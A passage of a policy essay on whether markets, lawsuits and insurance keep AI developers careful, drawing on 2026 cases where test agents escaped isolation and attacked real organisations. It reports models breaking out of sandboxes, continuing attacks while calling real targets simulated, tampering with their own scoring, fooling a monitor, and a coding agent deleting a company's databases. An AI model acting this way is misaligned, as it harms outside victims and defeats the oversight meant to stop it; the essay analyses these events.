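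Most victims did not discover the harm themselves. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first set of cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The online library where Mythos 5 had published a software package removed it automatically after about an hour, but nobody traced the package to Anthropic. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

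These cases came to light because Hugging Face detected its attacker and said so publicly. OpenAI then recognised its own agents in the attack, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed its findings. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could investigate a break-in. If the agents had attacked only victims who noticed nothing, the chance of discovery (d in the formula) would have been much lower.

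Developers can also keep quiet about what they know. The Straits Times says that OpenAI chose not to disclose the attack on the wiki until Reuters reported it. Anthropic reported its own cases voluntarily, even though two of the victims had not noticed, so incentives or conscience can also lead developers to disclose. A company in its position may also fear that the facts would look worse if they came out later.

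METR wants outside researchers to investigate this kind of misbehaviour, including how training caused it and whether the developer's remedy will work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks and access to records beyond the period of the incidents. OpenAI's six-day arrangement was much narrower, though it began while the company was still working out what had happened.

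### Carelessness and misalignment

Much of the evidence points to ordinary carelessness. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the system. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the problem had not realised that agents were working together. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

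Anthropic made a simpler mistake: it and a testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody checked the connection before the tests began. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. When a model found real companies online, it often described them as part of the simulation. In July Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

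By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that conclusion. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record of its attack, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic decided that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

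The lower rate is encouraging, but it may not carry over to real systems. In that simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The research model in the July report had also looked reassuring, because it stopped once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

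Carelessness can also produce misalignment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks from its own collection, all of which allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's publicly available models did not go as far in the same simulations. A careless developer that lets such tasks into training may therefore get a more dangerous model and then fail to contain it.

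Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they broke out through unknown flaws, so correct configuration might not have been enough in that case. Working monitors and a decision to stop the test in June would probably have been enough. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar judgement.

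If carelessness was the main cause, Zuckerberg could reply that the remedy is easy and that developers now have a strong reason to apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded before any regulator required them to. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. In the most serious cases, staff must stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Anthropic built software that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and asked outside testers to check that each task has a solution. Both companies paused some work while they made these changes.

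This response shows that embarrassing accidents can change what a developer does internally, though the pressure came after the harm. OpenAI had already built monitoring software that would have caught the attack, but fear of such an accident had not led it to install the software on its most dangerous tests. Developers can learn from accidents that are small enough to recover from, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm would do damage that a developer could not repair.

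Victims may also be reluctant to confront a developer they do business with. OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

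### Zuckerberg's self-improvement dilemma

In his September post, Zuckerberg expects a developer that neglects alignment to fall behind. In Meta's August essay, he predicts that once AI can improve itself without human help, any developer that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power towards doing so will also fall behind. He calls this a dilemma, and of all his views it fits worst with the claim that markets suffice.

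Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. Suppose a developer with 2% of the world's computing power achieved this and kept the method secret. It would then have about twice the effective computing power of all other developers combined. With a 100-fold gain, any developer with more than about 1% of the world's computing power could overtake the rest combined. Zuckerberg fears that the result would be a single superintelligence that nobody could check.

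Competition rewards work on self-improving AI even when no customer sees it. A developer that paused to examine its AI might permanently lose its lead, while a rival that continued would soon have better products to sell. Customers would have no reason to punish the rival, because its products might serve them very well. Developers therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma that alignment was supposed to remove from the market for household agents.

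Zuckerberg considers a scenario in which several developers build self-improving AI at about the same time and their systems keep one another in check. He doesn't want to rely on the systems being benevolent, so he proposes that people direct most of the world's AI towards their own goals. Meta, other developers and cloud companies would together build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving people the "significant majority" of it.

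People may have most of the computing power but not most of the intelligence. Suppose developers give 80% of computing power to people and 20% to self-improvement, and the 20% becomes 100 times as efficient. If the people's portion becomes no more efficient, they have only about 4% of the total effective computing power. If developers quickly pass on the improvement, people get their 80% back. Zuckerberg can say that he wants developers to do this, since he calls keeping powerful models in-house the most dangerous scenario. But his scheme then depends on developers sharing their best methods when they have the most to gain from keeping them to themselves.

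The proposal also needs the joint restraint that the September post seems to make unnecessary. Under Zuckerberg's own premise, a developer gains by quietly putting more than its share of computing power into self-improvement. Customers can't see how a company divides its computing power, and he proposes no way to check. Amodei suggests a wait before a new model may help build its successor, which would slow this internal work directly, whereas a fixed share of computing power would let that work run at full speed.

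Zuckerberg is willing to have developers coordinate if self-improving AI shows signs of harm. This is a large concession, but coordination would begin only after those signs appeared, and developers would have to recognise them and tell their rivals. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the records of its incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

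Zuckerberg does not expect every self-improving system to be aligned with people. He thinks such a system by definition pursues its own goals, and that this is not harmful in itself as long as people overall hold more power. The definition is debatable, since a developer could set the goal and approve each change. But if it is right, customers' demand for obedient agents gives little assurance about self-improving systems, which matter most in this scenario.

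### AI at work inside the developers

The dilemma concerns AI that improves itself without human help, but developers already use AI for much of the work around their models. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual ways of monitoring them, and that it was producing training tasks faster than its automated checks and human reviewers could examine them. People still judged the tasks that its software flagged, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

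In Anthropic's search for further incidents, an automatic scan reduced the 481 million records to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At a minute per record, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. An earlier search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed the records that contained the fourth incident. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and it is building tests in which models continuously attack the barriers around those systems.

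These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe how much work AI handles. They do not measure how much research it could do unaided, because people still chose the questions and decided what to do about the answers. Companies that sell AI also gain if their models look productive, and a company that argues for pacing may gain if self-improvement looks close.

Wijk and colleagues provide an outside view of AI as a researcher. Their GPT-5.6 Sol agents used about $400,000 of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents often failed to highlight the most important findings, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

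## Do lawsuits and insurance make developers bear the cost of harm?

If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may have no subscription to cancel, but it can sue. Zuckerberg's post relies on the threat of such lawsuits to protect people who are not customers.

The threat of a lawsuit leads a developer to spend more on preventing harm when the developer expects victims to find out who hurt them, win their case and collect damages.

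### What a victim has to prove

Most such claims fall under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them, even if they had no contract with that party. In the United States, tort law comes mostly from state courts and differs between states.

The usual claim is negligence. The victim must show that the developer had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. OpenAI might therefore struggle to defend not running its existing monitoring software on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

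OpenAI also could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally lax. American courts ask what practice was reasonable, and a common practice can still be unreasonable, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out. The paper argues that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may therefore already carry legal weight.

A developer's liability to strangers is less clear when their losses are purely financial. American courts often refuse compensation when carelessness costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property, and much of a hacked company's loss is staff time, which is a financial loss of this kind. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should allow such claims when a model does something closely comparable to serious human wrongdoing. Hacking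 into a company's systems would probably meet that test.

Victims can also sue over a defective product, sometimes without proving that anyone was careless. But courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, and a victim who claims a model's design was defective may have to describe a safer design, which is hard when even the developer cannot say which part of the training produced the behaviour. The law already relaxes this requirement for some ordinary products. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, a jury may infer a defect without hearing which part broke. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence claims involving AI.

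### Lawsuits over chatbots

Causation is particularly hard to prove in the lawsuits families have brought over chatbots and suicide. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died in April 2026. His parents say that ChatGPT drew him into months of dark philosophical discussion, and that 23 days before his death he asked it directly about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene or warn them. A court would have to decide whether he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and it could not settle that from the record of his conversations alone. His parents' case is one of three against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing the plaintiffs, announced on 16 October.

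In January 2026, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, its founders and Google agreed to settle five earlier lawsuits (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Megan Garcia had filed the best known of these in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide that February. The companies did not immediately disclose the terms. No jury decided whether they were responsible, so other developers can learn little from the settlements about what a court would make them pay.

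The suits may still have changed the products. In autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT after the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued it. This is some of the best evidence for Zuckerberg's view, because both companies acted before any court had held them liable. But they also faced bad publicity and new laws in California, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

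Two lawsuits against OpenAI involve a victim who was not the one using ChatGPT. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates say ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that her estate's pending suit in state court was not reason enough to dismiss his estate's case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. A victory for Adams' estate would matter more to Zuckerberg's argument than one for a user's family, because it would make a developer pay for harm to someone who was not its customer.

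### Claims and investigations after the agent attacks

Courts have not yet had time to decide what developers owe the victims of the 2026 agent attacks. Insurers who specialise in AI think the largest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. That estimate also covers claims over chatbots and copyright, and the insurers have an interest in a high figure because they sell policies.

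Regulators can investigate even when victims don't know that an AI harmed them. In September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares that the FTC had sent it an investigative demand. Axios says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure did not prompt it. An investigation may end without a penalty.

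### Meta's $17 billion settlement

Meta's August settlement over social media addiction shows how slowly such cases can move. Instagram launched in 2010. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that 29 states sued in 2023 and that Meta settled in the second week of the trial. By then, many of the children the states wanted to protect had grown up.

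Reports put Meta's total settlement at between $16.68 billion and $18 billion. The usual figure, $17 billion, is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Random Lengths News, *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement in Landmark Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026). Meta will pay over ten years. If it pays in equal instalments at the end of each year and could otherwise earn 8% a year on the money, a $17 billion settlement costs it about $11.4 billion in today's terms.

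Before the trial, the states had discussed penalties of between $200 billion and $1.4 trillion. When Meta settled for $16.68 billion, its shares rose 2.3%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement with states over social media harms to children*, which relays a Reuters report. Investors had presumably expected a larger penalty. The rise in share price does not prove that Meta paid too little, because the states never had to prove how much harm it had done.

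The settlement may affect Meta's products more than its finances. It requires changes that years of customer choice had not brought about. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and be able to contact the states' lawyers directly. Meta had previously promoted a voluntary "Take a Break" feature, but 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document shown at the trial.

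Meta may have to pay much more. Earlier in 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million, and a judge later added $567 million. Meta plans to appeal, and it faces thousands of other suits. The total might eventually deter other companies, but it would affect a developer's decision about whether to release a model this month only if the developer cared about payments it might make ten years later.

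### When the harm is larger than the company

Slow payment is still payment. For a very large accident, the developer might be unable to pay at all.

Suppose an accident that would do $500 billion of harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the developer can lose at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve the chance. It would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion) but the developer only $0.5 billion (0.5% of $100 billion), so a developer that counted only its own losses would not take the precaution.

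A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court awards. It then has too little reason to be careful, since other people bear the losses it cannot pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

The example assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence law, a developer that took the precaution might owe nothing if the accident happened anyway. The precaution would then save it the full 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is still less than the precaution costs. The table repeats the calculation for richer developers.

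| Most the developer can lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Only under negligence |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

These savings are correct only if victims always win. If they won half the time, every saving would halve, and even a developer with $500 billion to lose would not take the precaution under strict liability.

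Leading developers are richer than the one in the example. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value the company at over $1 trillion. Its shareholders could therefore lose far more than $100 billion, so they have a reason to want caution. But most of that value depends on future sales and would shrink if Anthropic caused a disaster. The company has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, so suppliers might compete with victims for what remained. An engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company is worth, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction.

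### Charging developers for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold AI developers liable for creating uninsurable risks before those risks lead to catastrophe. The best time to do so, he says, is when a smaller accident reveals such a risk. The developer would then pay punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

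For the $100 billion developer, $400 billion of the possible harm would fall on other people, which at a 1% yearly chance averages $4 billion a year. Suppose the same dangerous behaviour also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident, and the precaution halves that chance too. If a court charged $40 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay $4 billion a year. The precaution would then save it $2 billion a year in punitive damages on top of the original $0.5 billion. The total of $2.5 billion equals society's saving, so the developer would buy the precaution.

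But to set the right sum, the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the correct award would be $4 billion. Experts disagree about the danger of advanced AI by much more than a factor of ten, and a jury would have little to guide it. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one.

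American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards should reach ten times the victim's compensation. If a small accident did $10 million of harm, punitive damages of $40 billion would be 4,000 times that amount. Weil's remedy would therefore require a large change in the law.

Such awards might also make developers less honest. Anthropic reported its models' break-ins voluntarily, but a company that expected each report to cost it billions would have a strong reason not to report them, unless the law punished concealment even more severely.

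Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which works only if insurers are willing to sell it. If the law made the developer insure against the full $500 billion, and insurers judged the risk accurately, the premium would be at least $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. The developer would then spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $2.5 billion in premiums, before any accident happened.

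### What insurers will cover

Nobody sells enough insurance to cover a $500 billion accident. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. Reaching $500 billion would take 10,000 such policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, CBS News reports.

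Insurers can pay for house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down in the same year. But a fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

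A law that required full cover would therefore stop developers from building any model that insurers thought capable of catastrophe. Lawmakers could require a smaller amount, perhaps $1 billion, but then most of the catastrophic loss would still fall on other people. Smaller policies might still improve safety, because insurers often test an AI system before they set a price and can make safeguards a condition of cover. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could also refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

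Insurers are already limiting what they will pay when ordinary businesses use AI. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies published optional wording that excludes injuries and damage caused by generative AI. One insurer, Berkley, wrote a broader exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes, however, that insurers had put few AI exclusions into use. Most policies still do not mention AI, so customers may learn whether they have cover only after making a claim.

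By contrast, many insurers that cover cyberattacks now state that their policies include AI, though they may pay much less for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a customer with $5 million of cover who could claim only $500,000 for an AI loss. Some policies may also pay only for unauthorised access. Such a policy might pay nothing in a case like that of a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent with valid login details deleted the company's databases and backups in April 2026.

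Insurance exclusions could put some pressure on developers, because a business without cover has more reason to demand that its AI supplier pay for accidents. Anthropic discloses in its filing uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses however large. Sellers adds that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that insuring its directors and officers is getting more expensive. Liability is therefore already costing Anthropic money. But customers negotiate indemnities to protect themselves, and people outside the contract can't negotiate one.

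### Is liability enough, and should the law limit it?

Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. In a passage of his November essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that developers who fail to take reasonable care should pay for the harm in proportion to their fault. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Zuckerberg's post, by contrast, proposes no binding rule that would apply before harm occurs.

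Legal scholars are also divided. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly. One advantage of liability is that it lets the developer, which usually knows more about its models than a regulator does, choose the cheapest effective precaution. This advantage weakens as the possible harm grows, because a developer that cannot pay for the harm has less reason to look for that precaution.

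Other critics think American tort law is already too harsh. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, complains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that juries often find fault with products that expert regulators have judged safe. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all received some protection from lawsuits, and warns that liability could halt software innovation. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he imagines a man who sells water that gives people human intelligence. Ball thinks nobody could run such a business if they were liable for everything their customers later did with their minds.

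That objection is good against making developers pay for every misuse of their models, but weaker against negligence claims, which require the developer to have been careless. A reply to Ball on Hyperdimensional points out that somebody has to bear the loss, so if a careless developer does not pay, an innocent bystander must.

Limits on liability would change developers' incentives even if developers had enough money to pay damages. The table shows what the developer that can lose $500 billion would save, under strict liability with hypothetical caps, by spending $2 billion on the same precaution.

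| Law | Developer's yearly saving | What victims of the accident receive |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $2.5 billion, so it takes the precaution | $500 billion |
| Liability capped at $10 billion | $50 million, so it declines | $10 billion |
| Same cap, and the government pays the rest | $50 million, so it declines | $500 billion |
| No liability for a developer that follows safety rules, which do not require the precaution | Nothing, so it declines | Nothing from the developer |

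Some people in the industry have called for the government to cover the largest losses. As the table shows, this would compensate victims without giving the developer a reason to protect them. The government could create some incentive by charging developers a premium based on their risk, but it would have the same trouble as insurers in estimating that risk.

Congress could also limit liability by stopping states from applying their own rules. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules because he thinks a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also doubts that judges have the necessary expertise. The Institute for Law & AI published a reply arguing that he understates the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Because most American tort law is state law, a broadly worded moratorium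 could block many of the lawsuits that Zuckerberg's argument depends on. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, may already protect developers from some claims. It largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to Hindustan Times, Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less, because their models contribute to the content. If courts ruled that it does cover chatbots, families suing over a chatbot's words could lose even with strong evidence that those words caused the harm.

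## Do competing developers hold back when it costs them?

A developer that expects angry customers and lawsuits may still release a risky model if getting ahead of its rivals is worth more. A simple game-theory model shows how large the expected punishment has to be to deter the release.

### A race between two developers

Two developers each have a new model that needs more safety work. Each must decide whether to hold its model back or release it now, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their profits in invented units.

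| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

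Suppose departing customers and lawsuits cost a careless developer p on average. Releasing then brings 10 − p or 5 − p, and waiting brings more once p exceeds 2. Zuckerberg in effect claims that p is already large enough, while his critics think it is too small.

The threshold rises if AI helps to build its successors. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit concerned about catastrophic risks, points out that a developer pausing for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all of the rival's research, the same pause might put the developer several months behind, and the gap would keep growing. If releasing alone then brought 15 and left the other developer with nothing, a developer whose rival was waiting would wait too only if p exceeded 7.

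AI has not taken over all of that research, but a pause already sets a developer back further than it used to. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, according to the software blog Tech Trenches. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At that rate, a developer that pauses for six weeks gives up about as much progress as it used to make in twelve.

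Punishment also deters less when rivals share it. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the description of its business and risks that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Suppose a careless release causes a total loss of 3. If the careless developer bears all of it, releasing alone brings it 7, so it waits. If its rival bears half, releasing alone brings it 8.5, so it releases.

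Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented a more detailed model of a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score wins, where a team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

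Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ d / e

With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4 with the same lead, the leader can maintain 0.5. Doubling the lead doubles the safety level the leader can maintain, up to the maximum of 1.

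In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, danger tends to grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, which is a concern because AI developers publish their test scores. The model leaves out customers and courts, so it cannot refute Zuckerberg's argument, but it does predict that a developer will hold back most readily when it is well ahead.

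In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that market, legal and reputational incentives encourage responsible development, but that competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety. Their remedies correspond to changes in the game's payoffs, such as raising the 3 that a cautious developer gets when its rival races ahead, or lowering the 10 that the rival gets. They also wanted developers to trust each other more. Trust makes no difference in the original game, because releasing is always the better choice. But if the payoff for releasing alone fell from 10 to 7, each developer would wait as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

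### Five cases of restraint in 2026

In 2026, three developers held something back without a law requiring it. The table leaves out Anthropic's summer suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because export controls forced the suspension.

| Held back | How long | Stated reason | Cost | Who can check | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release of Muse | "Several months" | Safety and security | No figure published | Meta only | Meta did not ask them to wait |
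| Anthropic's general release of Mythos | February to June | Danger of misuse | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | Outsiders could see the wait from April, when Anthropic announced the model | Kept developing, and OpenAI soon had similar capabilities |
| Some of OpenAI's training | About two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Security after the Hugging Face attack | No figure published | Mostly OpenAI | No matching pause announced |
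| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, and further training | Missed its planned October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No figure published | Outsiders can see that OpenAI did not release it, but not why | Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next flagship | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection against theft, and better alignment | Possible lost revenue, with no figure | Anthropic only, though the law punishes false statements in an S-1 | OpenAI proposed limits but no matching delay |

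Meta's delay is the least informative of these. Mathur reports that Zuckerberg described it as part of Meta's "day-to-day work" and "clearly the right thing for people and for us". Technology companies often delay products that aren't ready, and nobody outside Meta knows how much safety contributed to this delay. If even a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg says, Meta could have given up a lot by waiting several months. But Meta was not leading the field, so it had less of a lead to lose.

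Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote on X that doing so had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Armstrong and his co-authors' model predicts such caution, since Anthropic could give up part of its lead and still stay ahead. The estimate is Amodei's own, and he published it months later while defending his company's record.

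Delaying Mythos hardly hurt Anthropic's sales at the time. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to the German stock-market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Customers kept buying its other models while they waited for Mythos, so the delay may instead have weakened Anthropic's position later in the year.

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack by its agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez calls the decision expensive and admirable. But the attack had already embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and another might have harmed it far more than the two-week pause.

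OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports Zuckerberg better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September to answer the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which draws on Reuters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next releases. OpenAI needed a strong reply and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but within a week of Opus 5.5's release the press reported that OpenAI had shelved it.

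OpenAI therefore held back just when a rival had moved ahead, which is not what one would expect under the racing model. The fault also fits Zuckerberg's account. Paying customers would complain about an agent that exceeds its authorised scope, so OpenAI might have lost sales by releasing it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how a developer treats a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people. OpenAI was also facing investigations, and it had the original GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

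### The pretraining delay that nobody outside can see

Amodei announced a six-week delay on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed stronger safeguards and better alignment than it could yet provide, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News, the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make the models harder to steal, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei said the delay would last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

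Tech Trenches scornfully argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic's paid products arrived on schedule, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The blogger does accept that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the S-1 would expose the company to legal action.

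Anthropic disclosed the delay in its S-1 five weeks before Amodei's essay, saying it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the essay, Amodei gave alignment as a further reason. A thief could sell or copy Anthropic's most valuable product, so commercial interest is enough to explain the security part of the delay, without any concern for strangers.

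An embedded evaluator could confirm when training was due to start and when it actually started. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but most of the delay came after it left. Amodei writes that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, so outsiders may be better able to check the next delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt, and that Amodei does not say that anyone will check the wait or publish a log. A study of how to control a long-running agent, for example, might also teach Anthropic how to make agents run longer. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and thinks an evaluator could judge such cases.

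### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

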